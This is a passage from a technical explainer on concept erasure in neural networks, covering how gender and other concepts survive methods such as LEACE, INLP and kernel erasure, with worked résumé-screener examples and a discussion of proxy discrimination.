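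The product h₂h₃ equals a²C, which averages σ² for women and −σ² for men. If the tester adds this product to the representation as an extra activation, a linear probe can read gender from its sign. The theorem from *LEACE* also applies to a representation that includes the activations and all their pairwise products. It implies that some quadratic predictor, which can use both, beats a constant guess if and only if the groups differ in their means or covariance matrices.

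Linear erasers do nothing to bring the second condition about. An eraser of the form Ah + b changes each group's covariance matrix from Σ to AΣAᵀ, so the difference between the groups becomes

$$A(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0)A^{\top}$$

For a concept with two values, LEACE's matrix A maps only one direction to zero, the difference in means δ. Any difference in covariance among the remaining directions survives. In a representation with 768 activations, the groups can still vary differently in 767 dimensions.

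Small differences can add up across many dimensions. Suppose 768 normally distributed activations are independent and have the same means for women and men, but each has a variance 10% larger for women. No linear probe beats a constant guess, but a probe that sums the squared deviations from the mean identifies gender with about 82% accuracy.

### How a ReLU unit carries a product

An activation equal to aC may look contrived, but a single ReLU unit can produce one. Suppose a unit adds gender to experience, and a lies between −1 and 1. For a woman, the sum 1 + a is never negative, so the unit outputs 1 + a. For a man, the sum −1 + a is never positive, so the unit outputs zero. One formula covers both cases:

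$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + C) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a + C + aC)$$

The unit passes on experience for women and blocks it for men. Linear erasure removes the C term from the unit's output but leaves the aC term.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, derive a version for features of any size. Let b be the value of the concept and a the value of another feature. Comparing the unit's output for b and −b isolates the part that depends on the sign of b:

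$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(a)\,\mathrm{sign}(b)\,\min(|a|,|b|)$$

Linear erasure removes the ½b term. The other term has the same sign as the product ab, and its size depends on whichever of a and b is smaller in magnitude. If a and b are independent and symmetric about zero, this term is uncorrelated with both, so a linear eraser aimed at b leaves it in place. A later layer that also receives a can recover the sign of b from this term, because the term has the same sign as b when a is positive and the opposite sign when a is negative.

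The argument doesn't depend on ReLU's sharp corner, which the smooth activation functions in many other models lack. Fel and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that four smooth units can approximate a product as closely as desired, provided the activation function is curved at zero. These units can be wired in the same way as the four that compute f.

### Gender after linear erasure

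An obvious repair is to run linear erasure on an expanded list of features that includes products of activations. Kernels make this practical. A kernel is a similarity function that equals the dot product of two expanded lists, so an algorithm that needs only dot products can run without computing the lists. With two activations, for example, the kernel (xᵀy + 1)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two activations, their squares and their product. A linear classifier on those features could predict gender from the product h₂h₃. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to infinitely many features.

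In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels to extend RLACE, the game between a probe and an eraser. They used GloVe vectors for 15,000 words, half leaning towards "he" and half towards "she". For each kernel, they approximated the expanded features with a list of 1,024 numbers and deleted one direction from it. A linear classifier on the altered list did no better than chance.

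A model cannot use the expanded list directly, because its later layers take ordinary activations as input. The team therefore trained a small network to produce new 300-number word vectors whose expanded features matched the altered list. They then trained new classifiers to predict gender from these vectors. Some classifiers used the eraser's kernel with the same settings, while others used a different kernel or the same type with different settings. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network, with 128 hidden ReLU units.

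| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Mixture with learned weights | 69% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Mixture with equal weights | 49% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |

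After linear erasure, a linear classifier predicted gender with 54% accuracy and a polynomial classifier with 98%. The figure for recovery after linear erasure is over 99% in the paper's introduction, but no higher than 98% in its detailed results. Erasing gender with a nonlinear kernel hardly helped. An MLP still scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser used, and a polynomial classifier scored 98% even after erasure with polynomial kernels, because the classifier's settings differed from the eraser's.

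Protection varied even against the same kernel. The 59% for polynomial kernels is an average over 18 settings, and in three of them accuracy was still between 88% and 93%. The deletion had succeeded on the expanded list, so converting back to ordinary word vectors must have reintroduced gender information.

Erasure fails to transfer between kernels because each kernel measures different features, and removing gender from one set of features need not remove it from another. Suppose an activation x is equally likely to be 1 or −1 for women. For men, it is 0 half the time and otherwise equally likely to be √2 or −√2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so no quadratic predictor of gender from x beats a constant guess. But |x| averages 1 for women and about 0.71 for men, and a network with two ReLU units can compute |x|.

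A weak nonlinear probe can therefore be as misleading as a linear one. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel, including the sigmoid, predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, the sigmoid classifier scored 49% in every row of the table, although the MLP could still predict gender from the same vectors. A tester who used the sigmoid classifier as the only nonlinear check would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

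A standard measure of bias also failed to detect the remaining information. Ravfogel and colleagues measured how much more strongly male names than female names were associated with scientific rather than artistic fields. The score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 for every kernel, including the linear one. The measure averages similarities between groups of words, so it can improve greatly even when individual vectors still reveal gender.

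The word vectors may overstate how easily gender survives. The gender labels came from each vector's own position along the line between "he" and "she", rather than from human judgement, and the dataset kept only the words at the two extremes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tested a wider range of data. They applied LEACE to three sets of fixed representations and trained MLPs to predict the erased concept:

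| Representations | Concept | Constant or random guess | MLP before LEACE | MLP after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | Gender leaning | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| BERT vectors of short biographies | Gender of the person | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Vectors of tweets from a sentiment model | African-American or Standard American English | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

The biographies are the most informative case because they describe real people and resemble résumés. Removing one direction with RLACE had reduced a linear classifier to chance on such biographies, but an MLP lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after LEACE removed one direction. Errors in estimating the direction are unlikely to explain this, since the training set contained about 260,000 biographies.

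LEACE did make gender harder to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the help of a probe, which increases when the labels are harder for the probe to learn. LEACE raised this from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits for the biographies. The remaining information was also spread across many dimensions. Even with an eraser designed for nonlinear information, they had to reduce BERT's 768 dimensions to 250 before the MLP's accuracy fell below 60%.

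These figures show that the information is present, but they don't show that a model with fixed weights would use it. An MLP probe uses thousands of labelled examples to learn how to decode the trace, while the later layers of a finished model can only apply their existing weights.

### An image model that made the trace linear again

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire followed what happened to an erased concept in the layers above the erasure. They used DINOv2, an image model from Meta, to classify photographs of birds as landbirds or waterbirds, and they erased the concept of background (land or water). The background always matched the type of bird in the training images, but each bird appeared against both backgrounds in the test images.

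They placed LEACE at block 9 and trained the whole network with it in place. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen water image higher than a randomly chosen land image, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At block 9, the direction that had originally indicated the background scored 0.44, and a newly trained linear probe scored 0.59. Nonlinear probes scored above 0.98.

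LEACE had made the average representations of land and water images equal, but information survived in their covariance matrices, which still had different principal directions. A nonlinear probe restricted to the two directions of greatest variance scored 0.842. The new linear probe's score of 0.59 also suggests that the means still differed slightly on test images, as expected when an eraser is fitted to a sample.

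Within two layers, linear probes could read the background well again. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear units above the erasure, which can combine their inputs into approximate products and so turn a difference in covariance back into a difference in means. A tester who trains a linear probe only at block 9 would see an almost complete erasure and miss the later recovery.

The experiment shows that a network can carry a concept through a LEACE erasure and recover it with only a few layers of computation. It does not show whether a frozen model would do the same. Training continued with the eraser in place, so the lower layers could strengthen the nonlinear trace and the upper layers could learn to decode it. A test of an explanation inserts the eraser into a finished model, whose upper layers were never trained without the linear copy of the concept.

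### How common such traces are

The ReLU identity suggests that nonlinear traces should be nearly everywhere, since any unit that adds a concept to another feature creates one. Fel and colleagues checked this in a small network that had not yet been trained with erasure. The network took seven independent random numbers as input, one of which served as the concept, and made a yes-or-no prediction that depended on all seven. It had 32 activations per layer, with one block of ReLU units below the point of erasure and another above it.

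After ordinary training, deleting the one direction that covaried with the concept left nothing for a linear probe to recover. An MLP probe, however, still explained 90% to 93% of the concept's variance across five copies of the network. In untrained copies with random weights, it explained 94% to 95%. The remaining information therefore came from the mixing of features in ReLU units rather than from training.

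The trace was also small. The part of the representation that carried it had a typical size of 8% to 9% of the whole, or less than 1% of the squared size. A probe can amplify a faint signal if nothing obscures it, and little could obscure it in a noise-free network with seven inputs. In a large model, thousands of other features might obscure a trace of that size. The small network supports the claim that such traces are widespread, but provides little evidence of how strong they are in practice.

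The best evidence here of how much information survives erasure is the high accuracy of MLPs on erased embeddings. This evidence covers only gender and dialect, in word vectors and text models from 2018 or earlier. It does not show how much survives for other concepts, such as an applicant's experience, or in the large language models that an employer would use today.

There is also a good case that models store many concepts mostly in linear form. If a concept had an important nonlinear part, nonlinear probes should beat linear ones before any erasure, but for gender they barely do. On the original word vectors, the linear kernel did as well as the others, with over 99% accuracy. On biographies, a linear classifier reached 99.3% and the MLP 99.4% in Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments. The nonlinear information repeats what is already available linearly, so it becomes important only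 after an eraser has removed the linear information.

The way networks compute also favours linear storage. Each unit first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so every unit in the next layer can use a linearly stored concept directly. If the concept is stored as a product, further units must decode it first. Fel and colleagues cite arguments that nonlinear features are hard to use in models that read their features linearly, and findings that networks learn linear structure before products.

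Amnesic probing experiments with LEACE also provide some behavioural evidence that BERT uses the linear copy of part of speech. For a concept like this, an erasure test can correctly detect that the model uses the concept even if nonlinear traces remain, provided the model cannot fully compensate by using those traces.

Some features have more complicated shapes. Fel and colleagues point to recurrent networks that store information in the magnitude of their activations and to language models that arrange some features in a circle. They add that a linear probe may still be able to read a concept from a curved arrangement. Whether it can depends on which concept the tester chooses.

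If a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, each month has its own mean. A linear probe can then partly identify which month a text mentions, and LEACE can remove the differences between those means. But the even-numbered months are also evenly spaced around the circle, as are the odd ones, so both groups have their mean at the centre. A linear probe therefore can't tell whether a month is even-numbered, even before erasure, and LEACE has nothing to remove. A tester using a linear probe for amnesic probing would stop there and treat the concept as unavailable, although the position on the circle determines it exactly.

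## Features that correlate with the concept

A representation can predict a concept without encoding it. If most nurses in a set of résumés are women, an activation that records only whether an applicant has worked as a nurse will also predict gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) distinguish such features from traces of the concept itself in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They call a feature concept-causal if changing the concept in the input changes the feature. Replacing "Mary" with "Martin" and "she" with "he" on a résumé would change any linear copy or nonlinear trace of gender, but not an activation that records nursing experience.

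### A screener that reads only occupation

Suppose a hospital uses the résumé screener to fill nursing posts. One layer has two activations, h = (C, Q). C encodes the applicant's gender, 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and Q encodes the applicant's occupation, 1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer. Half the applicants are women, half are nurses, and C and Q agree for 90% of them. The later layers use only Q and recommend an interview when it is positive. The screener outputs the explanation, "The decision rests on nursing experience. Gender played no part." Changing the name and pronouns on a résumé would never change the screener's decision.

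A tester who knew where the layer stored gender could delete the first activation, leaving (0, Q). The output would stay the same, and the tester would correctly conclude that gender itself had no effect. But a new probe could predict gender from occupation with 90% accuracy. To make the probe fall to chance, the tester would have to keep erasing, which would remove information about occupation.

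LEACE does remove the remaining covariance. The mean representation is (1, 0.8) for women and (−1, −0.8) for men, so the difference in means lies partly along the occupation activation. LEACE measures gender from the first activation, which gives it exactly, and subtracts C times (1, 0.8):

$$r(h) = (0,\ Q - 0.8C)$$

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Before erasure | First activation deleted | After LEACE |
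|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Male nurse | 5% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.8) |
| Female engineer | 5% | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1.8) |
| Male engineer | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) |

The average is now 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 for women and also zero for men, so linear guardedness holds. But the activation that the model uses previously depended only on occupation, and now it also depends on gender. It is always 0.2 or −1.8 for a woman and −0.2 or 1.8 for a man, so its value determines gender exactly.

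The test's result depends on how the model uses the activation. A screener with a cut-off at zero makes the same decisions as before, because the signs have not changed. With a cut-off at 0.5, the altered screener would interview only male nurses. If the model instead converts the activation x into an interview probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a female nurse's chance falls from 73% to 55% and a male nurse's rises from 73% to 86%. The tester would wrongly conclude that the original model had used gender.

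### Why probes pick up correlated features

In this example, the first round of INLP does better than LEACE. The first activation predicts gender perfectly, so a least-squares probe puts no weight on occupation, and deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, Q). But occupation still predicts gender, so the next round deletes it too, which leaves no information for the screener to use.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the damage can begin in the first round, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers max-margin probes, which place the boundary between two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples. Probes trained with logistic loss approach the same boundary if the groups are separable and training runs long enough.

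For example, let g be a gender feature that is 1 or 3 for women and −1 or −3 for men, and let m be a profession feature that is 1 for nurses and −1 for engineers. Suppose that all women with g = 1 are nurses and all men with g = −1 are engineers, while applicants with a stronger gender signal may have either profession. A probe that uses only g classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest applicants are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that gives g and m equal weight also classifies everyone correctly, but its nearest applicants are at a distance of √2 (about 1.41). Adding the profession feature moves applicants with a weak gender signal farther from the boundary, and those with a strong signal move closer but stay at least √2 away. Max-margin training therefore produces the mixed probe, although it is no more accurate.

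Deleting the mixed probe's direction, (1, 1), gives

$$(g,\ m) \;\mapsto\; \left(\frac{g-m}{2},\ \frac{m-g}{2}\right)$$

A classifier that used m now receives (m − g)/2 instead. When the gender signal is strong, this value is −1 for female nurses and −2 for female engineers, but 2 for male nurses and 1 for male engineers, so a classifier that sorted these applicants purely by profession now sorts them purely by gender. Further rounds of INLP cannot restore the original profession feature. The two features now differ only in sign, so deleting the one remaining direction would set both to zero.

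Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and on a simpler model that adds up word vectors. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Concept to erase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "no" and "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from wording and location |
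| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain number words? | Sentence length |

They drew 10,000 examples from each of the three real datasets and generated 1,000 synthetic sentences. They varied κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the concept label agree, where 0.5 means no correlation. For each task they trained a "clean" classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, such as sentences without negation words, so the concept could not help it predict the task label. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP. If INLP removed only the concept, the classifier's accuracy should have stayed the same.

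On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to that of random guessing at every level of correlation above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic sentences, it eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Retraining the final layer after each round reduced the loss, but accuracy still dropped by more than 20% when the correlation (κ) was above 0.8.

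Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues changed a sentence's length by adding or removing a meaningless word and measured how much the prediction moved. With κ at 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure, so INLP had made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored.

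Amnesic probing would have counted each drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifier used the concept. One weakness of the experiment is that a classifier trained on a single value of a concept has no incentive to use the concept, but might still use it when it varies. The comparison across levels of correlation is more convincing, because the MultiNLI classifier was clean in the same sense at every level, yet INLP reduced it to guessing only when the erasure data correlated negation with contradiction.

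### Information within each occupation

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al., November 2026), which is motivated by privacy, separates two ways of inferring a concept from a representation. For example, a hospital might share representations of medical images so that others can predict a diagnosis, W, while hiding a sensitive attribute, Z. Guessing the attribute from the diagnosis alone, which is possible to some extent, is called imputation. Conditional leakage is the information about Z that the representation adds to that guess, and it can be seen among examples with the same W.

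In the nursing example, W is occupation and Z is gender. The representation (0, Q) has no conditional leakage, because it is the same for all nurses and the same for all engineers. After LEACE, every female nurse is at 0.2 and every male nurse is at 1.8, so anyone who knows an applicant's occupation can infer their gender.

To measure imputation, let β be the difference between two shares, here the share of women who are nurses and the share of men who are nurses. The best AUROC that anyone can achieve from W alone is

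$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

In the example β is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the ceiling is 0.9. If we pick a woman and a man at random and guess that the nurse is the woman, we are right 81% of the time and wrong 1% of the time. In the other 18% of cases both have the same occupation, and AUROC counts these ties as half right, for a total of 90%. If a probe on the representation scores above the ceiling, there must be conditional leakage. A lower score does not rule out such leakage, because an erasure may have disrupted the comparison between occupations while leaving gender readable within each one.

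He and colleagues then prove that an eraser cannot achieve linear guardedness both globally and within each value of W if W correlates with Z and the representation keeps a linear signal about W. Suppose that a linear score on the erased representation averages g₁ for nurses and g₀ for engineers, whatever their gender. Let π₁ be the share of women who are nurses and π₀ the share of men. Then the average score is g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for women and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for men. Subtracting one from the other gives

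$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(g_1 - g_0) = \beta\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates nurses from engineers on average.

In the example, LEACE kept some of the occupation signal, with averages of 0.36 for nurses and −0.36 for engineers. To keep that signal while making the averages for women and men equal, it had to create a gap of 1.6 between women and men in the same occupation. This tradeoff applies to any eraser, because the proof uses only the group means. A similar result holds for nonlinear erasure. If a representation is fully independent of gender but still carries information about occupation, anyone who knows the occupation can learn something about gender from the representation.

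Conditional leakage can occur even without a correlation. The product of gender and experience in the earlier example contains no information about gender on its own, but anyone who also knows the applicant's experience can infer gender from it.

He and colleagues propose erasing within groups instead. Their method, TC-LEACE, removes the difference in means between women and men among nurses, and the corresponding difference among engineers. With two values of W it removes at most two directions. Applied to the nursing example, it gives

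$$r_{\text{TC}}(h) = (0.8Q,\ Q)$$

TC-LEACE leaves the activation that the model reads unchanged. It replaces the gender activation with the best linear estimate of gender from occupation, so the gender activation adds nothing to what occupation already reveals. A probe can still predict gender with 90% accuracy, which the method allows by design.

### Chest X-rays and faces

The main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so β was 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886. The representations came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

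| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube, images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attack on new images scored 0.804, below the imputation ceiling. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still pick out those with a tube fairly well. LEACE also did most of its damage to the detection of treated pneumothorax, just as the female nurses' scores fell the most among nurses. The linear probe detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones before erasure, and less easily afterwards. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters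 of the loss in the linear probe's performance, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE.

This is a single pair of labels, and only 34 images in each of the five test sets showed a tube without pneumothorax. For a broader test, He and colleagues used CelebA, which contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They tested 85 pairs of attributes, with |β| between 0 and 0.684, with four general-purpose image models. After LEACE, the average AUROC for detecting the erased attribute among images with the same task label was between 0.860 and 0.900. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage in place.

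The incompatibility theorem accounts for only a small part of the information that survived, because it concerns linear information. On representations from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear probe reached 0.579 within groups, compared with 0.900 when He and colleagues also allowed neural network probes, so most of what survived was nonlinear. The linear part grew with the correlation, as the theorem predicts, reaching 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest correlations. The benefit of TC-LEACE was also concentrated in that third. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage in preserving the task was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

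Text models show the same mismatch between global and conditional leakage. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares several erasure methods using separate linear probes for each task label. On Bias in Bios, a set of biographies labelled by profession and gender, most methods met their target for global linear leakage but still had high conditional leakage.

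### Does a model that relies on postcodes use race?

Suppose a bank's model never sees an applicant's race but relies on zip code, in a city where the two are strongly correlated. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race, which describes a correlation in the population, from the claim that the model uses zip code as a proxy for race, which describes the model. People often confuse the two claims, but the second can be false when the first is true.

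One causal test is whether changing race would change the decision. If the tester changes only the applicant's race and keeps the postcode fixed, the bank's decision stays the same, so by this test the model does not use race. But race may affect where people live, for example through discrimination by landlords. Changing race would then change the postcode and, through it, the decision. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) discuss a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues that includes such indirect effects and counts a feature as a proxy only if the protected characteristic is among its causes. A feature that only shares a cause with race would not qualify. Tschantz finds this too narrow. An employer who wants to avoid high healthcare costs might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness and low costs both result from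 good health, and neither causes the other, but the question still works as a proxy for healthcare costs.

On an informational answer, a model uses information about race if it relies on something that predicts race. By this standard the bank does use information about race. But nearly everything predicts race to some degree. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, used to predict sickle-cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who relied on it was using race.

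Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine the two approaches. They say that a model has proxy use of race if some step in its computation both correlates strongly with race and influences the output. The correlation has to run in both directions. For a step X and a protected characteristic Z, they measure it as

$$d(X, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X, Z)}$$

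where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. They measure influence as the chance that the output changes when the step takes its value from another randomly chosen person. In the nursing example, occupation scores 0.36 for its association with gender and 0.5 for its influence. Whether that amounts to proxy use depends on the thresholds.

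Requiring a correlation in both directions excludes some harmless models. A bank might approve applicants from one mostly white and one mostly black postcode because both are suburban. The full postcode predicts race, but the bank uses only whether the applicant lives in either of those two areas, which does not predict race. The definition also covers a bank that favours white postcodes and hides the disparity by making offers in black postcodes to people who have shown little interest in a loan. Approval no longer correlates with race, but the model still contains a step that sorts applicants by race and affects the result.

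This definition depends on how someone has written the model, and not only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Datta and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. They list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have:

- A model uses race if race is an input that influences its output.
- Replacing race with something that predicts it perfectly does not change whether the model uses race.
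- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of race does not use race.

No definition based only on inputs and outputs can have all four properties. Suppose postcode reveals race perfectly, and a model raises an alarm if the race on a form differs from the race implied by the postcode. Race influences the model's output, so the model uses race. Now suppose a tester replaces the race on the form with a guess based on the postcode. The guess always matches the race implied by the postcode, so the model never raises an alarm. The second property implies that the model still uses race, but the third and fourth imply that a model with a constant output cannot. A neural network's computation can be divided into steps in many ways, so whether it counts as using a concept may depend on which steps the tester examines.

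Judging fairness means deciding whether relying on the feature is acceptable. Under EU law, treating people less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. A neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination, which is lawful if the employer can show a proportionate reason for it. Weerts and colleagues explain that courts may also find direct discrimination if a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic. In the Dekker case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as discrimination on grounds of sex. Such a link does not depend on a high correlation. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, so pregnancy status would score poorly on a measure that requires prediction in both directions. A postcode can predict ethnicity well without being inextricably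 linked to it.

Tschantz attributes to Prince and Schwarcz the view that whether a feature is a proxy depends on why it is useful. If postcode still predicts loan defaults among people of the same race, it carries other relevant information. Otherwise, the model was relying on postcode for what it revealed about race. Tschantz concludes that no single definition of "proxy" is correct and that the term covers several related concerns.

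An explanation such as "Gender played no part" could therefore make several different claims about the nursing screener:

| What the explanation might mean | How to check it | Result for the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Changing gender alone would not change the decision | Change names and pronouns but keep the work history | True |
| The decision is unrelated to gender | Compare interview rates | False: 90% of women and 10% of men get interviews |
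| Gender had no effect by any route, including careers | Model how gender affects people's occupations | Depends on why most of the nurses are women |
| The model did not rely on an unacceptable stand-in for gender | Make a legal or moral judgement | Depends on whether nursing experience is a fair requirement |

An explanation of this kind normally describes how the model reached its decision, so the first reading is the most natural, especially when the explanation gives nursing experience as a reason. On that reading, an erasure should leave occupation intact, and one that alters it has damaged another feature. On the second reading, occupation is a hidden proxy, and an erasure that leaves it intact is incomplete. LEACE removes everything that covaries linearly with gender, so its guarantee is closer to the second reading, and using it to check the first would test the wrong claim.

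### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Testing the first claim requires separating gender from the features that correlate with it, which is difficult if nobody has labelled those features. TC-LEACE needs labels for both occupation and gender, as does the simpler remedy of fitting LEACE to a sample in which equal shares of women and men are nurses. In such a sample, the difference in means would lie entirely along the gender activation, and LEACE would leave (0, Q). Balancing for occupation would not help with field of study, career breaks or any other feature the tester had not labelled. If the tester labelled many features, the groups that share the same value for every feature would soon become too small to use.

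Gao and Chen (2024) show in *MCCE* how unlabelled concepts distort estimates of a labelled concept's effect. They assume that a model's output is a weighted sum of concepts and that the tester estimates the weights by regression. If the regression omits some concepts, the estimated weights on the labelled ones can include the omitted concepts' influence. In the nursing example, the output depends only on Q, so the true weight on gender is 0. A tester who has labels only for gender would regress Q on C and get a weight of 0.8, the correlation between them, and more data would not correct this error.

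Gao and Chen measured the problem on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. Human editors had rewritten the reviews to change one concept at a time, which lets researchers directly measure each concept's effect on a model's rating. For a BERT model, the average error of a regression on the labelled concepts was 1.10 when one of the four labels was missing and 1.29 when two were.

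The pseudo-concept method adds features computed from the text that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts. It reduced the errors on CEBaB to 0.99 and 1.02. However, adding features to a least-squares regression does not change the existing weights if the new features are uncorrelated with the existing ones. In the nursing example, the pseudo-concept would be Q − 0.8C, which is what LEACE leaves behind, and the weight on gender would still be 0.8. The lower errors may therefore come from a better fit to each review's rating, and do not show that the method recovered the correct weights.

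## When the model can use what remains

If a newly trained probe can recover gender after an erasure, the information survived, but the model's fixed later layers may not use it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier critics of concept erasure showed only that someone could train a classifier to use the leftover information. To test an explanation, we need to know whether the existing model already uses that information.

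The objection applies to much of the evidence on nonlinear traces. The kernel experiments and Saillenfest and Lemberger's MLP experiments used newly trained classifiers. The DINOv2 bird classifier made the erased background linearly readable again, but it was trained with the eraser in place. Two other results concern frozen models. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from a lower layer of BERT, BERT's later layers made most of it readable again. One of Jiang's Mamba models still solved the parity task after INLP had reduced the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe almost to chance. Since the correct answer was the parity itself, the model must have either obtained it from something the probe could not read or computed it again in a later layer.

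Canby and colleagues also use classifiers separate from the model to check whether an intervention has worked. They train them on unaltered activations and apply them to altered ones. This is closer to a frozen layer's situation than refitting a probe after the erasure, because the layer was also trained on unaltered activations. But BERT's layers may still use the activations differently from any such classifier. To measure use directly, they feed the altered activations into BERT's own prediction layer and record the fall in accuracy.

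### Information for a particular reader

Whether leftover information matters depends on what reads it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) make this precise in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, using a measure called V-information, due to Xu and colleagues. Let V be a class of readers, such as all linear classifiers, and let q(C | h) be the probability that a reader q assigns to the correct value of the concept. The V-information that h carries about C is

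$$I_V(h \to C) = H_V(C) - H_V(C \mid h), \qquad H_V(C \mid h) = \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(C \mid h)\big]$$

The second term is the lowest cross-entropy loss that any reader in V can achieve with h as input, and H_V(C) is the lowest loss without it. The difference measures how much h helps predict C.

In the earlier example with three activations, linear erasure left (0, a, aC), where a is experience and C is gender. Linear classifiers can extract 0 bits of information about gender from this representation, while classifiers that can also use products of activations can extract 1 bit, the maximum for a concept with two equally common values.

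If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence. No computation on h can increase its mutual information with C, so if the activations have no mutual information with C, the model cannot use the concept. But computation can increase V-information when V is more limited. The later layer that computed f(h) = 2|a|C raised the information available to a linear classifier from 0 bits to 1.

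Mutual information is also too strict as a standard. *LEACE* points out that activations could, in the worst case, encrypt a concept so that no practical decoder could recover it. A frozen model is a far more limited decoder than either definition assumes, because its later layers compute one fixed function. A null verdict is justified only if that function cannot use what remains. Guarding against a class of decoders guarantees this only if the class includes the function or can imitate it.

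### A linear layer with two outputs

Suppose the tester erases gender just before the screener's last step, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and recommends an interview if the sum is positive. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, the decision reveals no more about gender than a linear classifier could recover from the erased representation.

Someone guessing gender from a yes-or-no decision can either guess "woman" for one answer and "man" for the other, or make the same guess for both. Either way, the guess depends only on which side of a linear boundary the applicant falls, so it is a linear rule applied to h and cannot do better than the best linear rule.

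The theorem assumes that readers output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on which side of the boundary an input falls. Ordinary linear guardedness does not protect against such readers. In the earlier example of four women and four men with equal average scores, a probe trained with cross-entropy learned nothing, but a rule that guessed gender from the sign of the score would be right for six of the eight. LEACE's guarantee therefore does not imply the protection in this theorem.

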